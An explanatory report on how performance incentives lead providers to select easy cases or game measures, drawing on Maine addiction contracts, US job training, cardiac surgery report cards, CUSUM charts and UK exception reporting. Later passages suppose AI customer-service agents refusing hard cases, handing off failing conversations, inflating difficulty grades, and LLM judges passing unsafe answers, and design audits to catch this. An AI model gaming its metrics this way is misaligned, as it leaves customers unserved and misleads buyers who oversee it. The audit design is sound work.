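Subtracting a comparison group also adds noise, because all four values vary by chance. With 1,000 clients behind each value in the table, the standard error of the nine-point estimate is 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 for the simple seven-point drop. Analysts usually obtain the estimate from a regression:

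*Y* = β₀ + β₁*G* + β₂*A* + β₃(*G* × *A*) + controls + ε.

*Y* is 1 if a client is among the most severe and 0 otherwise, *G* is 1 for state-funded clients, and *A* is 1 after the contracts begin. β₃ is the difference-in-differences estimate, and the controls account for other recorded differences between clients. In regressions, Shen also found that the contracts had a significant negative effect on the chance that a state-funded client was among the most severe.

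### Would the two groups have moved together?

The estimate depends on the parallel-trends assumption that the two shares would have changed by the same amount if the contracts had never begun. Nobody can observe this directly, but an analyst can check whether the shares changed by similar amounts before the contracts began, or pretend that the contracts began a year early and see whether the method still shows an effect.

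Shen's data include only two fiscal years before the contracts, which allows just one year-on-year comparison (quarterly figures would allow more). The midpoint of those two years is two and a half years before the midpoint of the three years after the contracts. If the state-funded share had already been falling by a modest 3.6 points a year relative to the Medicaid share, that trend alone would produce the nine-point gap.

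Medicaid can also change for unrelated reasons. *Datapoints*, an article on addiction treatment under Medicaid, mentions that several states widened eligibility while they were converting treatment to managed care. A similar change in Maine during these years would have altered the comparison group without affecting the state-funded clients.

Programmes could also affect the comparison group. If a programme became less willing to take severe clients, whoever paid for them, the share of severe clients would fall in both groups, and subtracting one change from the other would hide part of the effect. If it instead moved severe clients onto Medicaid where they qualified, the method would exaggerate the effect. Suppose each group has 1,000 clients, and 20 severe state-funded clients swap payers with 20 milder Medicaid clients. The severe share falls by two percentage points in the state-funded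 group and rises by two in the Medicaid group, so the estimate is −4 points, although the programme has treated the same people.

Selection on this scale could raise a success rate only slightly. The rise equals the drop in the share of severe clients times the difference in success rates between milder and severe clients. If 60% of milder clients and 30% of the most severe succeed, a nine-point drop in the severe share adds 2.7 points. Even if every milder client succeeded and no severe client did, the drop would add only nine points, so most of a 20-point improvement would need another explanation.

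### Turned away or referred

A client with a severe addiction who disappears from an outpatient programme may have gone home without treatment or entered a residential clinic that suits them better. The outpatient records look the same in both cases. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance‐based contracting*, argue that the old contracts gave programmes no financial reason to refer such clients elsewhere, even those they were badly placed to help, because revenue didn't depend on results. When it does, a programme gains by referring a poorly matched client to a better match.

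Lu and colleagues used Maine's data and found more referrals under the new contracts and a better match between the severity of clients' illness and the intensity of their treatment. They also estimated that "dumping", or getting rid of unprofitable patients, rose, but the increase could easily have been due to chance. This is weak evidence of harm, but it doesn't rule out that some programmes dumped patients.

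The explanations for Maine's improvement predict different things, so the studies can partly separate them.

| What programmes did | Success in the state's records | Success in accurate medical records | Severe share among outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated clients better | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Reported better results at discharge | Rises | No change | No change |
| Exaggerated severity at admission | Measured improvement rises | No change | Rises |
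| Turned severe clients away | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| Referred severe clients to more intensive care | Rises | Rises | Falls |

No single row explains all the findings. The growing disagreement between the two sets of records points to altered reporting, while the falling share of severe clients points to turning clients away or referring them elsewhere. The extra referrals suggest that the last row explains some of the fall, but they don't show how much. Better treatment may also have contributed. Shen's result is hard to explain by exaggerated severity, which would have raised the share of severe clients.

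The first evaluation's null result for hard-to-treat groups is consistent with Shen's finding, because a programme could keep serving the groups on the state's list while choosing the milder cases within them. Similarly, if a buyer of AI services requires a vendor to accept a quota of billing disputes, the vendor could still choose the easy ones.

### Other treatment contracts

Maine later redesigned its contracts to combine base payments with incentive payments and penalties, and began assessing performance every quarter instead of every year. Carlo and colleagues cite two evaluations, which found no change in the care that programmes delivered or in how much clients used it. One of them also looked for selection and found none. Because the scheme hardly changed behaviour, this is weak evidence about whether stronger incentives cause selection.

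Results were more encouraging in Delaware, which from 2002 rewarded outpatient programmes for filling their treatment capacity, keeping clients active in treatment and getting them to complete it. A larger share of clients met the participation requirements, even though the client population seemed to become more severely ill over the same period. If programmes had been selecting easier cases, the population would be expected to become less severely ill. The reward for full capacity may be part of the reason, since turning people away leaves places empty. Nobody tested this directly, and Carlo and colleagues rated the evaluation that reported these results among those at the highest risk of bias.

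One review covers 17 payment schemes for mental health and addiction care, only eight of which researchers had checked for gaming or selection. *Drug treatment service procurement*, a 2023 systematic review, reports that payment by results did not improve recovery from addiction. Clients waited longer and fewer completed treatment, though more stayed abstinent during it. If programmes had succeeded in picking easy clients, more clients would normally have finished.

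### Cream skimming in job training

The same worry arose under the Job Training Partnership Act, which funded training for disadvantaged Americans from 1983 until 2000. Local agencies ran the training and could largely choose whom to enrol, because far more people were eligible than they could serve. The federal government set performance standards, and states paid bonuses to agencies that exceeded them. The main measures were the share of trainees who had jobs when they left the programme and the wages they earned. Critics expected agencies to enrol the people most likely to find work anyway.

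*What Do Bureaucrats Do?* (Heckman, Smith and Taber, 1996) examined which applicants a training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, accepted. The caseworkers tended to favour people with poor job prospects, despite performance standards that rewarded results. The economists attributed this to the caseworkers' wish to help those who needed it most.

The study covered only one centre and compared applicants under the standards, not periods with and without them. The caseworkers might have favoured disadvantaged applicants even more if nobody had measured their results. An incentive can therefore push selection towards easy cases even when the people who enrol are harder to place than those who don't. Maine's records could show such a change because they began before the contracts did.

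Agencies also learned to control when a result counted. As Courty and Marschke describe in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), an agency recorded a trainee's employment status on the day it formally closed the trainee's file, which could be up to 90 days after training ended. The agency could therefore close the file at once if the trainee found work quickly, or keep it open while the trainee was still looking.

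Because bonuses depended on annual results, agencies could also benefit from choosing when to close files. Suppose an agency needs an employment rate of 70% to earn its bonus, and 80 of the 120 people who have finished training have jobs. If it closes every file, its rate is 67%. If it carries six unemployed trainees into the next year, its rate is 80 out of 114, or 70.2%. An agency with no hope of reaching 70% has the opposite incentive, which is to close all its unsuccessful files this year so that they don't lower the next year's rate.

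Courty and Marschke found that agencies timed their reports to increase their awards, and that this reduced the benefit of the training. Measuring coverage would not have revealed this, because the agencies hadn't turned anyone away. A buyer can prevent it by grouping cases by arrival date and checking each one after the same interval. For an AI service with a monthly target, a conversation that began on 30 June would count as a June case, regardless of when the vendor closes it.

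### Success and added value

A trainee who finds a job after training counts as a success even if she would have found it anyway, so her success is weak evidence of how much the agency helped her. To measure that, an evaluator has to know both *Y*₁, her chance of having a job with the training, and *Y*₀, her chance without it. The added value is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but performance standards rewarded agencies for *Y*₁.

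Selecting people with a high *Y*₁ can reduce the added value, increase it or leave it unchanged. The table compares two hypothetical towns. In both, people with recent work experience are twice as likely to find a job after training as the long-term unemployed.

| | Job rate with training | Job rate without | Extra jobs per 100 trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, recent workers | 80% | 70% | 10 |
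| Town A, long-term unemployed | 40% | 20% | 20 |
| Town B, recent workers | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| Town B, long-term unemployed | 40% | 30% | 10 |

In either town, an agency with 100 places that wants a high success rate will fill them with recent workers. This cuts the number of extra jobs the training creates from 20 to 10 in Town A, but raises it from 10 to 25 in Town B. The success rate is 80% in both towns, so it can't show whether choosing recent workers reduced or increased the number of extra jobs.

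A large experiment on the job-training programme made it possible to estimate *Y*₀. In the late 1980s, researchers at 16 sites randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants to a group that could receive training or a control group that could not. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) compared the programme's short-term measures with its estimated effects on later earnings and employment. The measures were only weakly related to these effects, and in some cases negatively. The economists concluded that cream skimming caused only small gains or losses in efficiency, because selecting applicants who were likely to succeed identified the people whom training would help about as well as selecting at random.

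That finding concerns total benefits, not fairness. If both groups gain equally from training, filling every place with people who worked recently does not reduce the number of extra jobs, but the long-term unemployed get no help. A state that created the programme for them would still have reason to object.

Measuring improvement instead of final success still rewards providers for choosing some patients over others. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service* describes a psychological therapy service for anxiety and depression where the definition of success determines which patients look worth treating. Suppose a depression scale runs from 0 to 27, a score below 10 counts as recovery, and a drop of at least six points counts as reliable improvement. A patient who goes from 12 to 8 has recovered but not reliably improved, while one who goes from 24 to 15 has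 reliably improved but not recovered. Switching payment from recovery to improvement therefore shifts the incentive from treating mild cases to treating severe ones.

Neither criterion measures how much therapy helped, since some patients would have got better without it. People often seek help when they feel worst, so those with very high scores tend to improve somewhat whatever the service does.

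The paper also argues that a service can drift towards the favoured patients without anyone intending it, as staff gradually adjust referrals and admissions to whatever seems to work. Software could drift the same way. A vendor that tests two routing rules and keeps the one with the higher resolution rate may end up avoiding hard cases, even if nobody at the company decided to.

For customer service, *Y*₀ is the chance that the customer's problem would be solved without the agent, perhaps by a help article or a member of staff. A buyer can estimate *Y*₀ much more easily than a training agency could, because the buyer can send a random share of conversations to staff and compare the results. An agent that resolves 95% of password resets may add little if customers could have reset their passwords from the login page.

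### Using these methods on AI services

Customers on older plans could serve as the comparison group, like Shen's Medicaid clients, as suggested earlier for Salesforce. But an AI vendor can change its acceptance rule for every customer with a single software update. Suppose an update cuts the share of hard cases the agent accepts from 80% to 60% in both groups. The difference-in-differences estimate would be zero, even though the agent now refuses twice the share of hard cases. A zero result would clear the vendor only if the buyer knew that the old rule still applied to customers on the older plans.

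A shared rule also makes the data look more informative than they are. With 50,000 conversations in each group, the standard error would be tiny, even though all of them might depend on one decision by one company. Treatment programmes in Maine could respond to the contracts separately, so researchers could check whether the pattern held across many programmes. A comparable test of AI services would require several vendors, or one vendor that sets acceptance rules separately for each customer.

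Introducing the contract in stages would help in the second case. A 1993 report to the Maine State Legislature proposed making performance-based contracts compulsory for addiction services from July 1995, for a regional mental health board from July 1996 and for several state departments from July 1997. Services still waiting to switch can then serve as a comparison group for those that already have. But addiction clients and prisoners might follow different trends, so it would be better to switch services of the same kind in random order. An AI vendor could move its customers to a new contract in random order over a few months, as long as it did not change the acceptance rule for those still waiting.

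The restraint that Heckman, Smith and Taber found in Corpus Christi may not carry over to software. Caseworkers meet applicants and may want to help them, and that motive is absent when a confidence cut-off selects the cases. A company could instruct its agent to prefer customers with harder cases, though the agent would then succeed less often. Employees who handle escalations might also notice that more hard cases are reaching them and complain.

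AI buyers have an advantage over Maine, which had to rely on programmes to grade the severity of their own clients. A customer's first message exists before the agent does anything, so the buyer can ask a person or another company's model to grade the difficulty of the case from that message, without revealing whether the agent accepted it. The grades will be rough, because a message such as "I have a question about my order" could lead to a ten-second answer or a week-long dispute.

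## Heart surgeons rated by published death rates

In December 1990, New York's health department published the death rates of bypass patients at each hospital in the state. Bypass surgery reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), the department began requiring these figures in 1989, after state data revealed large differences in surgical performance. New York added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for hospitals and surgeons that November. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were.

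These report cards involved no payments, but surgeons with bad scores could still lose work. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals’ performance*, a systematic review, cites two New York studies in which surgeons with higher adjusted death rates were less likely to get contracts and to be chosen by patients. A Pennsylvania study in the same review found no effect on referrals, so the reward for a good score may have been weaker there.

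In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said that because of the report cards, they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. But doctors who disliked the report cards had a reason to exaggerate their effects.

### Following every heart-attack patient

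In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for selection in the records of Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with all other states from 1987 to 1994. In their main analysis, they treated the report cards as taking effect in 1991 in New York and in 1993 in Pennsylvania. They also tried 1993 as the start date for both states, because New York surgeons had no individual scores before 1992.

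If a surgeon turns away the sickest patients, the surgical statistics don't include them. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed about 1.77 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons have little influence over who enters this group, because a heart attack is an emergency and the patient almost always stays at the first hospital that admits them. Bypass surgery, by contrast, is usually planned, and a surgeon can decline to do it.

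The economists measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the year before admission. These costs were recorded before the surgeon met the patient, so nobody could inflate them to improve a score. But the measure is crude, because about 70% of heart-attack patients had no hospital costs in the previous year.

| Average hospital costs in the year before admission | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
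|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The health of heart-attack patients changed by about the same amount everywhere, but the patients who had bypass surgery became a healthier group in the two states with report cards. In regressions with controls, the severity of these patients' illness fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states.

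The next table shows the estimated effects of the report cards in the year after a heart attack. It separates patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, about 29% of the total, from those who had not. Where the two assumed starting dates give different results, the table shows both ends of the range.

| Estimated effect of the report cards | No hospital stay in the previous year | Hospital stay in the previous year |
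|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | +0.8 to +1.4 points | −0.1 to +0.2 points |
| Had angioplasty (widening the artery with a balloon) | −1.7 to −1.0 points | −1.7 to −1.5 points |
| Readmitted with heart failure | −0.2 points | +2.1 points |
| Readmitted with another heart attack | −0.2 to −0.1 points | +0.4 points |
| Died | +0.1 to +0.4 points | +0.4 to +0.8 points |
| Hospital costs | +3% | +5% to +6% |

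The healthier group received all the extra bypass operations but gained little from them. The sicker group had more heart failure, and more of them may have died, although only the higher estimate for deaths is statistically significant. Costs rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

It is less clear how the harm came about. The sicker patients had almost as many bypasses as before. They had fewer angioplasties, but even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that would explain at most 1.7 points of the 2.1-point rise in heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care contributed. The share of all heart-attack patients who had a catheter examination of the heart within a day did fall by about three to four points.

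The evidence of harm to sicker patients is stronger than the evidence for the average effects. When the economists compared New York and Pennsylvania only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, sicker patients received about one fewer bypass per 100 patients and heart-failure readmissions rose by 1.5 points, but the rise in costs could have been due to chance. When they allowed New York and Pennsylvania to have their own trend, the average effect on heart failure disappeared, while the effect on sicker patients was still 1.6 points. With only two states in the treated group, another change in how their hospitals treated heart disease could also have affected the results.

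Some of the sorting was probably useful. After the report cards, the average severity of heart-attack patients' illness, measured by the patients' earlier costs of care, rose by about 14% at teaching hospitals in the two states. If those hospitals were better at treating difficult cases, the shift resembles the Maine referrals to more suitable treatment.

### Why other studies found fewer deaths

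Earlier studies of New York's report cards were more favourable. Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that fewer bypass patients died after the state introduced them, and Peterson and colleagues found no loss of access to surgery among the elderly. Dranove and colleagues also found a fall in deaths when they studied only people who had bypass surgery, with deaths within a year falling by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points relative to other states. Among all heart-attack patients, however, they estimated a rise of 0.45 points.

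The economists attribute the fall in deaths among bypass patients to surgeons operating on healthier people, but the severity they could measure explains little of it. Bypass patients with a hospital stay in the previous year were 2.7 percentage points more likely to die, so their share would have had to drop by at least 37 points to lower the death rate by one point. The fall was also about as large after the economists controlled for earlier hospital stays. Either surgeons were selecting patients on characteristics missing from Medicare's records, or surgery had improved, or both.

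The heart-attack data cannot settle this, because only 13% of those patients had a bypass. If better surgery cut deaths among the bypass patients by 1.2 percentage points, deaths in the whole group would fall by less than 0.2 points, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Following everyone shows what happened to patients who were turned away, but it dilutes the measured effect of any benefit to those who had surgery.

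The findings on access are closer than they first appear. In the main analysis of Dranove and colleagues, bypass surgery became more common overall and hardly changed for sicker patients. A drop among sicker patients is clear only in the comparison with neighbouring states. There is also evidence of selection in other treatments. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* cites studies finding that heart-attack patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood, were less likely to get angioplasty in states that publish results.

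Public reporting doesn't always lower death rates, either. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that mortality in Cleveland, which also had public reporting, fell at about the same rate as in the rest of Ohio. Across the wider literature, Leivaditis and colleagues find modest improvements in some outcomes, along with signs that surgeons avoid risky cases.

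One way to reduce selection is to publish results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation. California and Wisconsin did this, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that the states' report cards changed who had surgery. The rate of heart failure among heart-attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points. However, the federal government had already published similar figures for every state, so the new report cards may have added little incentive.

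The equivalent for an AI service is to follow every customer who asks for help, including those whom a filter or the agent sends elsewhere. The buyer would need to list the cases before the service can influence the list, then check every outcome, regardless of who handled the case. The number of earlier complaints a customer has made could serve as a measure of difficulty that the agent can't alter.

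In the opening example, refusing 300 hard cases cut the overall success rate to 58%, but that figure doesn't count any refused cases that staff later solved. If staff solved 60 of them, 640 of the 1,000 customers would get a solution, down from 700 when the service accepted everyone. If staff solved 150, the total would be 730, so customers would be better off, though the buyer would also have to pay for the staff's time.

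### What risk adjustment leaves out

Both states adjusted their death rates for severity, so refusing sick patients should not have improved a surgeon's score. Risk adjustment starts by using recorded characteristics, such as age and diabetes, to estimate each patient's chance of dying. These chances add up to the surgeon's expected number of deaths, and a common measure of performance is the ratio of actual to expected deaths. According to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, Pennsylvania's report card covers surgeons with at least 30 bypass operations and classes their death rates as higher than expected, as expected or lower than expected.

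Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients with a recorded risk of 2% and 100 with a recorded risk of 10%. The surgeon can tell that half of the second group really have a 5% risk and the other half 15%. The table shows the average result of four policies.

| What the surgeon does | Operations | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everyone | 200 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
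| Refuses everyone with a recorded risk of 10% | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Refuses only the 50 patients with a true risk of 15% | 150 | 7 | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| Operates on everyone but exaggerates their illnesses | 200 | 15 | 12 | 0.80 |

Refusing patients because of their recorded risk does not improve a surgeon's rating, but refusing patients whose high risk only the surgeon can recognize makes the surgeon look 36% better than expected with no gain in skill. A colleague who accepts the 50 refused patients will have 7.5 deaths when 5 would be expected from their records, and will look 50% worse than expected.

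Adding more information to the records can also give surgeons more room to exaggerate a patient's risk. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) explain in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* that the Parsonnet score, a standard measure of risk in heart surgery, leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of a patient's arteries, partly because both depend on the surgeon's judgement. If the score included them, a surgeon could overstate them, knowingly or not, and always seem to do better than predicted.

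Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if the adjustment were correct on average. First, good and bad surgeons may get similar results with healthy patients. Suppose both lose 1% of healthy patients, but the good surgeon loses 8% of sick patients and the bad surgeon loses 15%. The bad surgeon can hide the difference by treating only healthy patients. Second, surgeons may fear bad luck, since a few unexpected deaths could put them at the bottom of the ranking.

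An AI agent can also get information that the records don't show. A buyer might grade difficulty from the customer's first message, but an agent that asks two questions before handing over the case has more information than the grader had. It could keep the cases that turn out to be simple and appear more skilled than it is, even after risk adjustment. If the vendor's own software grades difficulty, the vendor can also improve its adjusted results by rating cases as harder than they are.

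### The cumulative sum chart

An annual report card can take many months to reveal a change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart updates after every case and raises an alarm once enough evidence accumulates. Steiner and colleagues adapted the chart, which was used in factory quality control, to account for patients' different risks.

Let *p* now be a case's predicted risk of failure, not its chance of success. The chart tests whether the odds of failure have changed by a factor *R*, such as 2 for a doubling. If they have, the risk of failure becomes *Rp*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*). Each case's score is the natural logarithm of how much more likely its outcome would be under the changed odds than under the predicted ones:

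failure: *W* = ln[*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)]

success: *W* = ln[1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)].

When *R* is 2, failures add to the running total and successes subtract from it. The total after case *t* is

*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ),

and the chart signals when *X*ₜ reaches a limit *h*. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long run of good results doesn't build up credit that would delay the detection of a later decline.

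In the opening example, the predicted risk of failure is 10% for an easy case and 60% for a hard one. With *R* = 2, a failure adds 0.60 to the chart's total if the case is easy and 0.22 if it is hard, because failing an easy case is stronger evidence of a problem. A success subtracts 0.10 if the case is easy and 0.47 if it is hard. A second chart, with *R* = ½, tests for improvement, so successes raise its total and failures lower it. An auditor checking for selective acceptance needs this chart too, because a service that selects on hidden difficulty will look as if it has improved. The table shows both charts over six cases.

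| Case | Result | Score, *R* = 2 | Total | Score, *R* = ½ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Easy | Failure | +0.60 | 0.60 | −0.64 | 0 |
| 2. Hard | Success | −0.47 | 0.13 | +0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3. Easy | Success | −0.10 | 0.03 | +0.05 | 0.41 |
| 4. Hard | Failure | +0.22 | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.07 |
| 5. Hard | Success | −0.47 | 0 | +0.36 | 0.43 |
| 6. Easy | Failure | +0.60 | 0.60 | −0.64 | 0 |

Neither total is close to 4.5, the limit Steiner and colleagues used to detect a rise in deaths. Starting from zero, a total would reach that limit after eight failures in a row on easy cases, or 21 in a row on hard ones.

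A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Raising the limit by one makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer, but delays the alarm by about 26 cases if the odds of failure double in the mix of cases above. At the British heart centre that Steiner and colleagues studied, a limit of 4.5 gave one false alarm per 9,600 patients on average, or about one every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would take an average of 215 patients to signal. A chart that simply added up actual minus expected deaths, with the same rate of false alarms, would take 485.

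The centre's records covered 6,994 operations between 1992 and 1998. Steiner and colleagues used the first two years to estimate how risk depended on the Parsonnet score, then ran the charts on the remaining five. Predicted risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%. (The published equation multiplies the score by 0.77, but the paper's own examples require 0.077.)

Without risk adjustment, the charts were misleading. Trainee surgeons were given simpler cases, and if an operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. The trainees' death rate was 2.5%, compared with 6.6% overall, and the unadjusted chart signalled in early 1995 that they were unusually good. The adjusted chart gave no signal for the trainees. It also removed a false alarm about an experienced surgeon who treated sicker patients.

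Adjusting for patients' preoperative risk doesn't fully correct for these takeovers, because the trouble starts after that risk is measured. The same problem would arise if an AI agent handed over conversations that were going badly and failures could be counted only against the person who took over. The buyer can avoid this by assigning each outcome to whoever started the case.

The predictions also need to come from a fixed period before the incentives changed. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* describes an earlier method that adjusts its estimates for recent performance. Steiner and colleagues warn that such updating can hide a gradual change, because each small decline becomes part of the standard for judging the next. A vendor that slowly tightened its filter for accepting cases could escape detection in the same way.

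### Why coverage needs its own chart

A risk-adjusted chart can miss selective acceptance because it includes only accepted cases. Suppose a service used to accept 90% of hard cases and now accepts 25%. If it still fails on 60% of the hard cases it accepts, as predicted, the chart gives no signal beyond the occasional false alarm.

A companion chart can monitor refusals with the same formula. It scores every hard case that a customer offers, counting refusals instead of failures and using a predicted refusal risk of 10%. Each refusal adds 0.60 and each acceptance subtracts 0.10. When the service starts refusing 75% of hard cases, the total rises by about 0.42 per case and reaches 4.5 after roughly 11 hard cases. A separate chart for easy cases would show whether the service was refusing hard cases in particular or accepting less work of every kind.

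The two kinds of chart together distinguish some explanations but not others.

| What the service does | Risk-adjusted success on accepted cases | Coverage of cases graded hard |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses more of the cases graded hard, without choosing among them | No change | Falls |
| Refuses more cases that only it can recognize as difficult | Rises | Falls |
| Does better work | Rises | No change |
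| Within the hard group, refuses the most difficult cases and accepts easier ones instead | Rises | No change |

Unlike the charts, a random audit can distinguish between the last two explanations, because the service must attempt the chosen cases whatever it has learned about them. If its success rate rises on those cases too, the work has probably improved.

Running many charts at once creates more false alarms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) raises this problem for monitoring many features of medical AI systems. If ten independent charts each update on every case and each produce one false alarm per 9,600 cases, together they would produce one about every 960 cases. An auditor can raise the limits to compensate, but would then take longer to detect a real change.

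### Using the charts on AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these charts to AI, mostly in medicine. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitoring platform on two commercial programs that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays, using old images from two British hospital groups to simulate live use. The charts checked whether the odds of a positive finding had doubled or halved, after adjusting for the patient's age and sex. The researchers set the limits so that about 5% of 5,000 simulated stable series for each finding would give a false alarm. The charts detected few changes.

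These charts track how often a program reports an abnormality, so they can run without anyone checking whether the diagnoses are right. A buyer could use the same design to track how often an AI service accepts a case, replacing age and sex with topic and graded difficulty. The buyer should also keep its own logs, because the platform in the study stored raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers collected the second site's data too late to analyse these charts there. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

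*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a chart without risk adjustment to monitor the share of cancers that a program detects. When the researchers simulated large shifts in patients' ages, the detection rate fell in some cases. A buyer could mistake such a fall for a worse model. *KAISEN* (2026) instead runs separate charts for different patient groups to monitor differences in a model's errors. The paper describes its method as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool.

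An AI model's own confidence could supply the predicted risk if it were accurate. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, extend the surgical chart to detect when a model's stated probabilities stop matching its results. Their method adjusts a probability *x* to

*g*(*x*) = δ*x*^γ/[δ*x*^γ + (1 − *x*)^γ].

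If γ is 1, this is the formula for changed odds given above, with δ in place of *R*. A γ below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, which corrects for overconfidence. For an image classifier that Franck and colleagues tested, δ was 0.89 and γ was 0.17, so a stated probability of 99% meant an actual chance of about 66%. The chart needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a buyer could run it without access to the model. But if the vendor both supplies the confidence scores and judges which cases succeeded, the chart could look normal even if the scores and judgments were both wrong.

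In one evaluation, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the medical answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. They propose having clinicians review randomly chosen cases and using a risk-adjusted chart to track how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues caution that a rise in disagreement could come from the judge, the system it grades or a change in the mix of cases. Zendesk uses a language model to decide which conversations count as resolved. Its customers could audit it in a similar way by having people review a random sample of all their conversations, including those the agent never handled.

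## Doctors in Britain who could exclude patients from their targets

From 2004, the National Health Service paid British family doctors partly by the share of their patients who met clinical targets, under a scheme called the Quality and Outcomes Framework. Doctors could leave a patient out of the calculation for any of nine stated reasons, a practice officially called exception reporting. They could still go on treating that patient, whereas a heart surgeon who wanted to keep a patient out of the statistics had to refuse to operate.

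All of the roughly 10,000 general practices in the United Kingdom had to report their results on 146 indicators. By 2005–06, an average practice with four doctors could earn about £130,000 a year from its results, according to *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008). Scotland ended its version of the scheme in April 2016, according to *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis*.

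Doctors could exclude patients who had ignored three invitations in a year, who were terminally ill or very frail, or who had just joined the practice or been diagnosed. They could also exclude patients who refused treatment, were allergic to the drug, could not tolerate it, or were already on the highest dose they could bear. The remaining grounds were a second illness that ruled out the treatment and the lack of a necessary test or specialist service.

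### What an exclusion was worth

Suppose a practice reports *P* patients with a disease, excludes *E* of them from a target, and meets the target for *N*. Its reported rate is

α = *N*/(*P* − *E*).

The overall success rate is *N*/*P*, and coverage is (*P* − *E*)/*P*. Each target carried a maximum number of points, *m*. Between a lower threshold *L* and an upper threshold *U*, a practice earned

points = *m* × (α − *L*)/(*U* − *L*).

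A practice earned no points at or below the lower threshold, *L*, and all *m* points at or above the upper threshold, *U*. *L* was 25% for every clinical target of this kind, and *U* ranged from 50% to 90%. For a practice of average size with an average number of ill patients, a point was worth £70 in 2004–05 and £124.60 in 2005–06.

One target asked doctors to check every two years that patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, were using their inhalers properly. It carried six points and had an upper threshold of 90%. Suppose a practice has 100 such patients, about the Scottish average, and has checked 80 of them, which earns it 5.1 points. If it excludes 10 of the 20 patients it hasn't checked, its rate becomes 80 out of 90, or 89%, and it earns 5.9 points. The extra 0.8 points are worth about £100 at the 2005–06 price, although the practice has checked no more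 patients. The sum is small, but the scheme had 65 clinical targets that worked this way.

Excluding one unchecked patient raises the rate from 80% to 80.8%, while checking one more raises it to 81%. An exclusion earns about four-fifths as much as a check and often takes less time. Twelve exclusions take the practice past the upper threshold of 90%, so a thirteenth earns nothing. If the upper threshold were 70%, even the first exclusion would earn nothing, because the practice would already receive full payment.

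### How many patients doctors excluded

Doran and colleagues studied exclusions in England in two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The first, from 2006, covered the scheme's opening year, when about 1% of practices excluded more than 15% of their patients. The second, from 2008, covered 8,105 practices, 96% of the country's total, in 2005–06. The median exclusion rate was 5.3%, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008). Doctors seldom excluded patients from targets for routine checks or offers of treatment, but did so more often when the target required them to give a treatment or achieve a result, such as controlled blood pressure. Doran and colleagues estimated that exclusions accounted for 1.5% of the scheme's cost, and concluded that fears of wide abuse "appear to be unfounded".

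The Scottish figures that Gravelle and colleagues collected for 2005–06 follow the same pattern. The last two columns give the share of patients who met the target, first among all patients and then among those left after exclusions.

| Target | Full payment at | Excluded | Met, all patients | Met, after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: measure blood pressure | 90% | 2.2% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
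| Heart disease: control blood pressure | 70% | 4.4% | 85.3% | 89.3% |
| Heart disease: measure cholesterol | 90% | 4.3% | 90.4% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease: control cholesterol | 60% | 10.6% | 72.0% | 80.5% |
| Heart disease: prescribe a beta blocker | 50% | 27.6% | 54.7% | 75.6% |
| Lung disease: check inhaler technique | 90% | 7.5% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
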